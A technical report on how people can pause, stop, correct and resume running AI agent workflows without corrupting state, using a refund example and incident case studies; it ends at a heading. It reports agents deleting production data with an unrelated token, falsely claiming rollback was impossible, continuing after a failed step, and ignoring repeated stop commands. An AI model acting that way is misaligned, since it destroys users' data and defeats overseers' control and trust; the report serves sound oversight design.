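# Human override of running AI workflows: stopping, correcting and resuming without corrupting system state

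## What is a running AI workflow, and how can a person override it?

An AI workflow is a multi-step job that software carries out with the help of an AI model, usually a large language model. Companies use these workflows to answer customers, correct databases, change code and move money. A run is one execution of a workflow, from its start until it finishes or someone abandons it. Human override is any intervention by a person in a run that has not finished.

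Overriding a run is harder than closing a program because the run has usually changed things in other systems by the time a person steps in. Some of those changes only make sense together, so intervening between them can leave records that contradict each other.

This report uses one example throughout. A company owes refunds to 200 customers and gives the job to an AI workflow. For each customer in turn, the workflow issues the refund through a payment service, enters it in the customer's record and emails the customer the amount. The company expects the refunds to average $100.

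### Model, tool call, harness and effect

The workflow is built around a model, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines as a learned function from a context to an output. The context is the text or images the model receives, and a language model's output is more text. The model therefore cannot issue a refund itself. For the twelfth customer, it produces a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to use the refund tool with a certain account and amount. Ordinary software reads the request, passes it to the payment service, waits for the response, adds the response to the context and runs the model again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding assistant, describes the same loop.

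The harness is the software around the model. It determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the run's data is stored and when execution may stop. The model and harness together make an agent, a definition that became popular only in early 2026, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026). An effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the model, such as a payment or an email. Looking up a customer's balance is a tool call without an effect.

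A stop button acts on the harness, which can block any further tool calls. Typing "please stop" into the conversation only adds text to the model's context, so its next output may still be another refund request.

### The four places where state lives

The state of a run is the set of current values that matter to the job: who has received a refund, how much, and what comes next. Those values are stored in four places, and nothing automatically keeps the four consistent.

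The transcript is the sequence of messages, tool calls and results the model works from. Claude Code saves it to a file on the user's machine so a person can reopen the session later. If the result of a refund never reached the transcript, the model can get that information only through another tool call. Long transcripts also lose detail, because Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary when the context fills up. Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may disappear. The refund job could lose detail this way, since it needs at least 600 tool calls.

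The workflow also keeps its own record, perhaps a table in which the harness marks which customers are done. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep data between sessions, calls this record the task ledger. A typical fault is that the agent keeps treating a task as open after somebody has completed or cancelled it.

The outside systems hold the effects. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this state into local and remote parts. Local files and processes are on a machine where the harness can copy and restore them. Remote state, such as the refunds, belongs to a service provider, and the agent can read or change it only through the provider's interface.

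A supervisor seldom checks what has happened by directly querying a service such as the payment system. They rely on a progress bar, a list of steps on the screen or the agent's own summary, any of which can be late or wrong. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and noted that too little detail undermines oversight while too much overwhelms the user. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recommends using ordinary code to verify the real state instead of relying on the model's account of it.

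A person or harness can rewind some of these places and leave the others as they were. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. Restoring the old report does not undo the corrections in the database, so the two no longer match. Rewinding the conversation does not change the database either. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) includes this difference in its definition of an agent's state at time $t$, which is a pair $(E_t, W_t)$. $E_t$ is the agent's context and accumulated information, which the harness can always cut back to an earlier point. $W_t$ is the state of the world, and whether it can be restored depends on the actions that produced it.

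### Consistent state

The idea of consistency comes from database research. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, describes a system's state as records and devices with changeable values, together with assertions about those values, which Gray calls consistency constraints. A state is consistent if the assertions hold. For the refund run, a sensible set would be:

- Every refund at the payment service has exactly one entry in the customer's record, with the same amount.
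- Every customer with an entry has received one email giving that amount.
- The workflow's own record marks a customer as finished only if the refund, the entry and the email all exist.
- The supervisor's screen shows the number of refunds that the payment service holds.

Consistency means agreement with stated rules, so a workflow's state can be consistent and still wrong if the rules don't cover the mistake. If the workflow refunds a customer $110 instead of $100, then records and announces the refund as $110, all four rules hold. Catching the mistake requires a fifth rule, that the refund must match the amount the company owes.

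A run also breaks its rules during normal work. The first rule is false, perhaps for a second, between the refund and the entry for customer 12. Gray's remedy is the transaction, a group of actions that take effect either all together or not at all. But the refund workflow spans a payment company, a customer database and a mail provider, which don't usually share a transaction.

### Five overrides

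The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One of the ten principles in its companion report on managing agents is interruptibility, which means that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. Feng and colleagues describe a fifth override, takeover, in which the user takes control of the task environment or of particular steps.

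People intervene fairly often, at least in programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code interrupt about 5% of turns (a turn being one stretch of work by the agent) and experienced users about 9%. Of these interruptions, 32% were to supply missing context or corrections, 7% were to take the next step themselves, and 5% were because the requirements had changed. Claude classified the reasons, and most of the product's users are software engineers, so the shares may differ for a workflow that handles payments.

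**Pause.** A pause holds the run so that it can continue later. The harness must start no new tool calls and must keep whatever the run needs to continue, which depends on what happens during the pause. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared a brief interruption with the loss of the process doing the work. After the interruption, a stable identifier for the interrupted work and a resume operation were enough to continue. After the loss of the process, continuing required state stored outside it. Removing the resume operation turned recovery into failure in all 72 matched pairs of trials, and removing the outside storage was just as damaging when the process was lost. The result leaves open how well either mechanism works for other kinds of failure. A supervisor who pauses the refund run over a weekend should plan for the loss of the process.

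A person can **redirect** a run by changing its instructions while it continues. In Claude Code, a user can type a correction without stopping the run, and the message is queued until the current tool calls finish. Reconciling the new instruction with work already done is harder than delivering it. For example, if the user corrects a refund amount, the system must determine whether the change applies only to the remaining customers or also to those already refunded. *When Users Change Their Mind* (April 2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added, revised or withdrew a requirement midway, and found that even capable agents often continued on outdated assumptions. Newer models may do better.

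A **stop** ends the run, so no new tool call may start, whatever the model outputs next. For this reason, the Singapore companion report recommends that developers build the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop. Someone must also account for any in-flight action, which is one the harness has sent but whose result has not come back. Feng and colleagues ask whether the system should abort at once or finish the current step. Pressing Escape in Claude Code cancels the running tool call. But cancelling a refund request may only stop the harness from waiting for a reply, and the payment service may still issue the refund. If the user has queued messages, Claude Code sends them next, so a stop can turn into a redirection.

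**Reversing** a run means undoing the effects of its finished steps. To do this, a person needs a list of the run's actions with their identifiers and amounts, an operation that undoes or makes up for each action, and the authority to use it. Stopping the run provides none of these. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore that copy on request, but Anthropic states that this does not cover databases, deployments and other remote systems.

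When a person **takes over**, they do the work themselves, either by completing particular steps or by operating the same browser or account. The harness must not act on the job during this time, or both may, for example, refund the same customer. The person needs to know the true state of the job. Something also has to record what the person does, or the transcript will lack those actions at handback, when control returns to the automated run.

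### Which effects can a person take back?

How much an override can repair depends on whether the workflow's earlier effects are reversible. A reversible effect has an exact inverse. For example, an edit to a private file can be undone if a copy of the old version exists. Other effects can only be compensated for, which means taking a new action to make up for the completed one. Cancelling a booked ticket for a fee does not restore the earlier state, but it leads to one the customer can accept. Deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible. In an early version of this distinction, Gray set apart "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, and observed that the remedy for underpaying someone is a second payment. Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken an action that conflicts with the person's new wishes, the action's reversibility determines the unavoidable loss, which no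 better model or planner can reduce.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact reversal. The earlier state must exist in full somewhere, whoever restores it must already be able to do so without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An entry in a customer's record meets the first two if the harness saved the old value and has permission to write to the database. It fails the third if an outside accountant has already worked from the new figure. Restoring an old copy can also erase later work. In eight file tests in which someone else had edited the file after the agent, restoring the whole old copy erased that person's edit every time.

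Sources disagree about whether sending an email is irreversible. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classes it as irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders the same way. Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable, because the sender can follow up with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026) likewise lets a cancellation message offset a mistaken notification. Both positions are reasonable, since a correction may repair the consequences of a wrong email even though the recipient has already read it. The stricter reading is safer for deciding what a run may do without approval.

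Two estimates of how common irreversible effects are differ widely, but both can be right because one counts available tools and the other counts calls that agents made. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools and classed 333 (62%) as having no external effects and 115 (21%) as irreversible. Anthropic examined tool calls on its public interface, nearly half of them in software engineering, and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. Both estimates are uncertain. AI helped label the tools, and a coauthor's AI-assisted review agreed with 75 of 148 labels, mostly choosing a more severe class where it differed. Claude made the judgments behind Anthropic's figure.

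An undo button can hide these differences. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness and uses a separate label, "agent-reversible", for effects where the harness can restore the agent's own state, although the result may already have been visible to the outside world. *Task-State Governance* proposes that the rollback dialog mark every effect that the system cannot automatically undo or compensate for.

The refund workflow contains all three kinds of action. The harness can restore a record entry if it kept the old value. Recovering a refund takes effort and damages goodwill, and after settlement it may be impossible without the customer's cooperation. The harness cannot recall the email once it is sent.

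### The refund run at customer 84

After customer 83, a supervisor sees that the refunds average $110 instead of $100 and stops the run. The workflow has already sent the refund call for customer 84 but has not received a response.

| Customers | Refund | Record entry | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–83 | Done | Done | Done |
| 84 | Unknown | Not done | Not done |
| 85–200 | Not done | Not done | Not done |

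Of the job's 600 intended effects, 249 have happened, 350 have not, and the status of one is unknown. The company has paid the first 83 customers $9,130 instead of the expected $8,300. The supervisor cannot yet tell which customers received the extra $830, because every refund could be $10 too high or a handful could be far too high. All 83 customers have an email confirming the amount they received.

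The four places of state now hold different information. The transcript ends with a refund request that has no result. The workflow's record lists 83 finished customers, and the supervisor, who sees "83 of 200" on the screen, probably believes that 83 people have been paid. The payment service holds either 83 or 84 refunds. If it holds 83, the records agree and only the amounts are wrong. If it holds 84, one customer has received a refund that the company has not recorded, and nothing in the transcript or the workflow's record would show it.

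## What goes wrong when a person steps in midway?

The possible unrecorded refund to customer 84 is one of seven kinds of damage that a midway override can cause or fail to prevent. The refund run could suffer all of them:

- Half-finished groups of steps: the run stops after paying customer 60 but before writing the entry, so the company has made a payment that its own database lacks.
- Actions still in flight: the supervisor presses stop while the request for customer 84 is on its way, and the payment service pays it anyway.
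- Work repeated on restart: the restarted run finds no entry for customer 84 and sends a second refund.
- A stop that does not reach every worker: the harness has divided the customers among four processes, and one keeps paying after the other three have ended.
- A reversal that destroys good work: an engineer restores last night's copy of the customer database, which removes the 83 new entries and every change of address that other staff made today.
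- A person acting on a wrong picture: the supervisor assumes that every refund was $10 too high and asks for money back from customers who received the right amount.
- An override that comes too late: the supervisor notices the wrong average only after customer 200, when all the refunds and emails have gone out.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented failures of AI systems into similar categories. It separates cases in which a person had no real chance to step in from cases in which the person tried and failed, as when an OpenClaw agent kept deleting a Gmail inbox despite repeated commands to stop. Another category covers damage that nobody could undo. In 81 of the incidents, users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the system. The counts reflect what journalists and databases recorded, so they don't measure how common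 each failure is. The paper also finds that what a person can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how a company deploys an agent, and that the same model can fail differently in two set-ups.

Wrong information about the system's state often comes from the agent itself. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts two cases from 2025. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's production database (the live one a business runs on) and told the user that a rollback was impossible. The user tried the rollback anyway and got the data back. In the other, Google's Gemini command-line agent tried to create a folder, failed, and continued as if it had succeeded. It then moved the user's files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, the agent had only its own mistaken history to work from.

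### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A person with good intentions and full access can also multiply the damage. In 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, did this while trying to repair an automated trading system that did not use AI. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

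Knight's order router took in customers' "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had traded the requested number of shares. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to determine when a parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have sent child orders endlessly if anything had switched it on.

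In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to begin on 1 August. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July they installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag now triggered the use of the new programme on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

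From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not usually read messages of this type, and nobody acted on the warning before the market opened at 9:30.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but that information never reached the router. Senior staff could see a very large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected positions from several sources. Their monitoring tool also fell behind under the heavy volume and gave inaccurate figures.

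The technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had Power Peg on them and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the orders set off the same runaway behaviour there.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some stocks and a short position of about $3.15 billion in others. It lost over $460 million. The SEC did not separately report the losses that followed the removal of the new code, so its order does not show how much the attempted repair cost. Knight later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the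 rule on brokers' access to markets.

Removing the newest code was a sensible guess, because going back to the previous version often fixes a fault that appears just after a software release. It failed here because the code and the flag had to agree, and the staff had reverted only the code. The refund run could fail in the same way if its current refund tool expected amounts in cents and an older version expected dollars. If an engineer restored the older tool during an incident and the model continued to write 10000 for a $100 refund, the next customer would receive $10,000.

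An override is therefore a change to a live system, and it can contain errors. It needs the same precautions as any other change: working out what state it will produce, trying it on one server first and having a second person check it. An incident leaves little time for these steps, which favours an override that works without a diagnosis. Disconnecting the router would have stopped new orders from adding to the losses, whatever the cause. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

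### Damage within seconds

Knight's staff had three-quarters of an hour. The people responsible for two AI agents in 2026 had far less.

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment on 24 April 2026. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request to Railway, the company hosting PocketOS's data. Railway's service deleted the production database and the backups stored in the same volume. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

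More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Its customers could work again, but newer customers were missing from the restored database while the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

PocketOS did get its data back, though accounts written that weekend don't cover the recovery. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote for Railway that the company had recovered the database with all the customer's data. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, but its interface had made the backups look unavailable. In 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), both Crane and Railway's chief executive said the restoration took 30 minutes once they connected. That figure excludes the day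 or more before, when rental companies were rebuilding bookings by hand while customers waited for cars.

The second case rests on one developer's account, in a Reddit post that no longer exists. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the developer had asked Claude Code to repair some software for analysing stock-options data, working only on copies. Ten of eleven jobs went well. The last was to clear out an old test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. The cleanup followed them into the live project and removed about 55,550 files. Some 7,300 were meant to be deleted, but 48,218 were live. It also destroyed the file contents stored in Git, the version-control system, so thousands of files were still listed by name but could not be recovered. The agent told the developer afterwards. TechRadar's *‘Do not let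 programs run commands on your machine’* says the deletion took 103 seconds, or roughly 470 live files a second.

Some of the best measurements of how quickly a person can step in come from people supervising robots and cars. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 participants watched a robot and told it to stop when it made a mistake. If the first step was wrong, they took 5.1 seconds on average from the start of the robot's action, and the slowest took almost 13. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed research on drivers who must take control from an automated car. One analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.7 to almost 20. The distributions have a long tail of slow responders, so a system designed for the average driver would fail many people. In non-urgent situations,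 Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured takeovers of up to 25.7 seconds, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026).

After pressing the button to take over, a person still needs time to regain control. In the simulator experiment in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.1 seconds to press the button and another 3.9 seconds to regain control of the car. The slowest took 21 seconds to regain control after pressing it.

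| Event | Duration |
|---|---|
| An observer stops a robot that gets its first step wrong | 5 seconds on average |
| A driver presses the takeover button and regains control | 7 seconds on average |
| The PocketOS deletion | 9 seconds |
| The deletion of 48,218 live files | 103 seconds |
| Knight's runaway orders | About 2,700 seconds |

On these figures an attentive person could have reacted before any of the three failures was over. Nobody managed it, and slow reflexes were not the main reason. The damage that a run does before an override takes effect is roughly

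$$D \approx r\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

where $r$ is the rate of damage and the three times are those needed to notice the problem, choose a response and make the stop effective. Laboratory studies keep the first two short. Their participants know that something may go wrong, and most of the drivers receive an alarm. The developer who lost 48,000 files had no alarm, and a cleanup that deletes the wrong files looks much like one that deletes the right ones. At Knight, people noticed the positions at the opening and spent the time on finding the cause.

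At PocketOS, the obstacle was $t_{\text{stop}}$. Railway's API carried out deletions immediately, so halting the agent after it had sent its single request could not stop the deletion.

Watching more closely is of limited help. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had eight people supervise commercial agents and asked them about the controls. Six said that being able to take control still left them unsure when to check. The agents stopped for missing information, such as a login, but seldom asked whether the work so far was right, so users had to watch continuously to catch errors as they happened. A person who steps in may also be too late. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how the developer Sebastien Guillemot stopped a faulty cleanup midway and still lost the folder, but later rebuilt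 most of it from other records.

A faster response is not always better. Liang and colleagues report that drivers who have very little time to take over do so quickly but badly, often overreacting.

### Limits that must be in place before the run

An override works best against damage that builds up in many small steps. If the refund run handles one customer every six seconds, a supervisor who needs seven seconds to stop it lets through about one more refund, costing the company an extra $10 at the current average. If the harness has 50 customers in progress at once, the same supervisor lets through about 58 refunds, or $580, in those seven seconds, so the same skill is much less useful.

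No override can prevent some harms, however alert the person is. These include a single request with an immediate and irreversible effect, damage that finishes before anyone has reason to look, and mistakes in a run that nobody is watching. Only a limit set before the run can prevent them. The account where Knight's unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million in about the first second.

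How well a limit works depends on what it checks and when. Suppose the company gives the refund run a budget of $20,000, the total it expects to pay. If refunds average $110, the budget runs out after 181 customers, and the company has overpaid $1,810. Pausing the run for a person's approval after the first 20 refunds would cap the overpayment at about $200. Code that compares each refund with the amount owed before requesting payment would block the first wrong one. Knight also had a limit on order prices, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 had.

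Planned checks can save time. Zhou and colleagues calculated when an agent should pause for confirmation, and tested the schedule with 48 people who were correcting agents' mistakes. Compared with a single check at the end, the intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checks save time by catching errors before later steps build on them, so they would probably save less with an agent that rarely makes errors.

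Narrow permissions would have prevented both 2026 deletions. Crane had created the PocketOS token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete databases. Crane blames Railway for offering no narrower token, whereas Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. The deletion request would have failed if the token had been restricted to domains. The faulty cleanup could not have removed the live files if the agent had lacked permission to delete anything outside the test copy.

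Delaying a destructive action can give a person time to cancel it. Before the incident, someone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions. Such a delay is similar to, but simpler than, staging, in which the harness prepares an effect and releases it only after a later decision.

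Limits set in advance cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of, so a person must still be able to stop a run that stays within them but does the wrong thing. A limit can also cause the same damage as a supervisor pressing stop. If the refund run reaches its budget just after a payment and the harness halts it immediately, the customer's entry will be missing.

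## When is it safe to stop?

To avoid ending the refund run between a payment and its entry, the harness has to stop at a safe point, a moment when stopping leaves a consistent state. In the refund run, the safe points are between customers. Programmers faced the same problem within single programs decades ago, and the Java programming language eventually removed a command because of it.

### Why Java withdrew its stop command

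A Java program can run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that work on shared data at the same time. A programmer protects the data with a lock so that no thread reads it while another is halfway through changing it. To move $100 between accounts, a thread takes the lock, subtracts the money from one account, adds it to the other and releases the lock. Between the two changes $100 is missing, but other threads can't read the balances until the first thread releases the lock.

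Java used to have a command, Thread.stop, that ended a thread at almost any instant. According to OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024), a thread stopped this way released all its locks. Other threads could then read its half-finished changes, such as accounts with $100 missing. The program gave no warning, and the corruption could appear hours or days later.

Catching the stop and repairing the data is possible in theory but impractical, because the stop could arrive almost anywhere and the programmer would have to study every locked section for every possible interruption. A second stop could also arrive during the repair. OpenJDK's *Release Note* records that Java's developers began advising against the command in 1998, made it always fail from version 20 of the Java Development Kit, and removed it in version 26.

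The refund run is more exposed than a Java program because no lock hides the state in which a refund has been made but not yet recorded. If the run is stopped between those two steps, the refund stays unrecorded permanently.

### Asking instead of forcing

Java's replacement is cooperative cancellation. To stop a thread, other code sets a shared variable, which the thread checks regularly so that it can finish in an orderly way. The programmer puts the checks where the data is consistent. In the refund run, the harness would check a stop flag before starting on each customer.

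A thread cannot check anything while it is waiting, for example for a network reply. Java therefore has a second command, Thread.interrupt, which wakes a waiting thread. Some threads don't respond to that either. A programmer can sometimes close the connection such a thread is waiting on, but OpenJDK's developers know of no general method. Thread.stop would not have ended those threads either, so programmers lost little control when Java gave it up.

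Cooperative cancellation is still easy to get wrong. *Cancellation in Systems* (Sethi, Pan and colleagues, 2022) collected 156 cancellation-related bugs from 13 widely used distributed and concurrent systems, along with 62 cancellation feature requests.

Agent frameworks usually put their checks around tool calls. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a runtime for coding agents that handles interruptions at four points: after the model has produced its tool calls, just before each call, during a call, and after all the calls have finished but before the model runs again. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that passes the cancellation to every tool that can receive it. The harness also adds an explicit result to the transcript for each cancelled call, so that no request is left unanswered. For customer 84, the transcript would then end with "cancelled" because the harness had stopped waiting, although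 the payment might still have gone through.

These checks protect single calls, but the refund run needs each customer's three calls protected as a group. Suppose the model requests the refund, the entry and the email for customer 60 in one output, and the supervisor presses stop during the refund. A runtime that checks before each call will skip the entry and the email, leaving a payment without a record even though the runtime worked as designed. The company can prevent this by giving the model a single tool that carries out all three steps for one customer, so that the checks fall only between customers.

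The order of the work also affects how often it is safe to stop. A model left to plan the job might issue all 200 refunds, then write all the entries, then send all the emails. At two seconds a call, that takes 20 minutes, and at least one of the company's rules is broken from the first refund until the last email. If the model instead completes all three steps for one customer before starting the next, it reaches a safe stopping point every six seconds.

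Some frameworks make the abrupt stop the easiest to use. In OpenAI's software kit for building agents, the cancel command ends a streamed run immediately unless the programmer sets it to finish the current turn first. In a source code comment for AutoGen, a framework for teams of agents, Microsoft warns that immediate cancellation may leave the team in an inconsistent state and recommends a separate command that stops it gracefully.

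### Tasks that disappear while waiting

The fault in Thread.stop has returned in asynchronous code, where many tasks share a few threads and the program switches to another task whenever one has to wait. In the language Rust, the owner of a waiting task can drop it, and the rest of the task's code never runs.

The computer maker Oxide traced several cases of corrupted state to this behaviour. Its *Challenges with async/await in the control plane* reproduces the fault in a short program. A task takes a lock, removes a value from shared storage, waits a tenth of a second, puts a new value back and releases the lock. After a second and a half, another part of the program aborts the task. The abort takes effect during the wait, Rust releases the lock, and the next reader finds the storage empty. The program crashes nearly every time it runs.

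This can happen without anyone pressing a stop button. A timeout can cancel a task, and so can the failure of another task running alongside it. In Oxide's server software, a user who disconnected could cancel the code handling their request. If a company ran the refund job inside a web request on such a server, a supervisor who closed the browser tab could unintentionally stop the run between a payment and its entry.

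A later guide from Oxide calls a task cancel-safe if the program can drop it without consequences for the rest of the system. Damage occurs only if a task is not cancel-safe, something drops it, and a rule breaks as a result, so preventing any one of these prevents the damage. Oxide first fixed this by running each request in its own task, which continues after a disconnection. The code inside was still not cancel-safe, however, and Rust's compiler cannot detect the problem if someone later calls that code in another way.

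The guide also recommends splitting an operation so that the long wait comes before the effect. A program that holds a message while waiting for space in a queue loses the message if the task is cancelled. If it reserves the space before picking up the message, a program interrupted during the wait loses only its place in line. Similarly, when the payment service limits the number of requests per minute, the refund harness could wait for its turn before it starts work on a customer.

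### Temporal's two commands

Temporal is software for running long business processes. A company writes each process as a workflow, which is code that decides what happens next, and as activities, which do the outside work, such as calling a payment service. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* describes two ways to end a workflow that is already running. Cancellation lets the workflow's code clean up:

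1. The supervisor sends the request and gets an immediate acknowledgement. This means only that Temporal has accepted the request, as an answer on Temporal's forum explains in *When a Workflow is cancelled, how is the ongoing execution handled?*
2. Temporal records who asked and why, and schedules a task so that the workflow's code can respond.
3. Temporal passes the cancellation to the running activity when the activity next sends a heartbeat, a short signal that it is still working. An activity that never sends one runs to its end.
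4. The workflow's code runs whatever cleanup the company has written, such as adding the entry for a refund that has already gone out.
5. The workflow closes.

Temporal's *Cancellation* shows that cleanup needs its own cancellation token, because the request that ended the main work would otherwise cancel the cleanup too. The workflow in the guide's example ends as "Completed" because the code reports success after cleaning up. A supervisor could therefore see "Completed" beside a refund run that got only as far as customer 84, unless the programmer has made the code report the cancellation.

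When a workflow is terminated, Temporal records the event and closes the workflow immediately, without notifying the workflow's code. An activity may keep running after its workflow has closed. Temporal compares termination to killing a process and recommends it only for a workflow that is stuck and cannot respond to cancellation.

In Temporal's Java version, programmers also choose what the workflow does about an activity that is still running. The workflow can wait for the activity to finish or confirm the cancellation, send the cancellation and move on immediately, or move on without sending it. Only waiting is safe for the refund run, because otherwise the cleanup might query the payment service before customer 84's refund has gone through, find nothing and mark the customer as unpaid.

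Heartbeats determine how soon an activity can detect a cancellation. The example in Temporal's *Long-Running Activity* reads a large file and sends a heartbeat before processing each line. An activity that handled all 200 customers could send a heartbeat and check for a cancellation before each customer, which would make each heartbeat a safe point.

But Temporal's software does not forward every heartbeat, so a cancellation can arrive late. In *How to set heartbeat timeout to handle heart beats and cancellation*, a forum user reported delays of up to 80% of the heartbeat timeout, which is how long Temporal waits for a heartbeat before it treats the activity as failed. With a 30-second timeout, that would be 24 seconds, or four more customers. When the user set the timeout to five seconds, working activities sometimes failed with timeout errors. The user was running an old version of the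 client software, so newer versions may behave better.

### What does waiting cost?

Suppose that each refund, entry and email takes two seconds, that the model's own time is negligible, and that the supervisor presses stop at a random moment. The delay and the damage then depend on where the harness allows the run to end:

| Where the run may end | Longest wait | Average wait | What the stop can leave |
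|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | None | None | One call with an unknown outcome, every time |
| After any call | 2 seconds | 1 second | A refund without an entry (1 in 3), or an entry without an email (1 in 3) |
| After any call except the refund | 4 seconds | 1.7 seconds | An entry without an email (2 in 3) |
| Between customers | 6 seconds | 3 seconds | Nothing unfinished |

Finishing the current customer before stopping does not cause an extra refund. The harness starts no new customer after the supervisor presses stop, so the payment already under way is the last one whichever rule applies. In the running example, the workflow would have completed customer 84's refund, entry and email, leaving 84 customers finished, 116 untouched and none in an uncertain state.

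Waiting to stop lets the workflow send one more email, which the harness cannot recall. A supervisor who suspects the refund amounts are wrong may therefore prefer the rule that forbids stopping only between a refund and its entry. The company can send the missing email later with the right figure.

The choice matters more when many customers are in progress at once. With 50 runs at random stages, stopping each one after its current call would leave about 17 refunds without entries. Stopping them all immediately would leave 50 calls with unknown outcomes, about 17 of them refunds. Letting each run finish its customer would still take no more than six seconds.

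Waiting makes sense when it would do less harm than stopping and having to repair a half-finished group. For the refund run, the harm from waiting is one email. At Knight Capital, finishing a step would not have justified letting the faulty router continue. An immediate stop is also right if an attacker has gained control of the agent, since the attacker could use the remaining calls.

### From request to forced stop

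The program may never reach a safe point, for example because the payment service has stopped responding and the call hangs. Designers therefore usually ask the program to stop, give it a grace period, and then force it to stop if it is still running.

On Unix-like operating systems, a program can catch the SIGTERM signal and tidy up before exiting, but it cannot catch SIGKILL, which ends it immediately. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, sends SIGTERM first, waits 30 seconds by default and then sends SIGKILL.

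Eino, a framework for building agents, applies the same sequence to tool calls. According to CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, a programmer can stop an agent immediately, after the current model output, or after the current tool calls. The guide advises setting a time limit on any stop that waits for a safe point. If the limit passes, the framework stops the agent immediately. The framework then reports whether the agent stopped as requested, had to be forced to stop, or had already finished. A supervisor needs that report because, after a forced stop, someone must check what the last call did.

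The grace period has to be longer than the longest normal wait for a safe point. CloudWeGo's example uses five seconds, which would be slightly too short for the refund run's six-second cycle. One stop in six would arrive during the first second of a customer's refund, and the forced stop would then interrupt the email, leaving it unclear whether it was sent. Ten seconds would cover every normal case.

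Makers of industrial machines draw a similar distinction. The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Category 2 brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on, much as a pause does. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

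Some machines stop faster when the motor still has power to brake them. Without power, a heavy saw blade spins until friction stops it. Likewise, killing the harness does not stop a refund that is already in progress.

Operators also have milder measures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers provide a graduated series of them, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it and finally ending it. Slowing the refund run to one customer a minute would give a supervisor time to investigate a suspicious average while the run stayed consistent.

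### Does software need an orderly stop at all?

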